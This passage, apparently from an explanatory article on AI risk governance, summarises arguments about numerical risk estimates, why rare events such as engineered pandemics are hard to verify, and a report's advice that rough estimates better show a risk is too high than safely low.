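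Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime losses and it doesn't happen, the model's designers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is very hard to refute. Cybercrime predictions can be checked this way because attacks happen every day, but rare events offer few such checks. If someone puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 1 in 10,000 a year, a century without one would give us almost no evidence about whether the true figure was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

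*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends that risk estimates inform decisions about AI without determining them. Rough estimates are more useful for showing that a risk is much too high than for showing that it is low enough. Experts who disagree by a factor of ten can still agree that a risk is thousands of times over a limit, but a developer can't rely on an estimate that is just below the limit.
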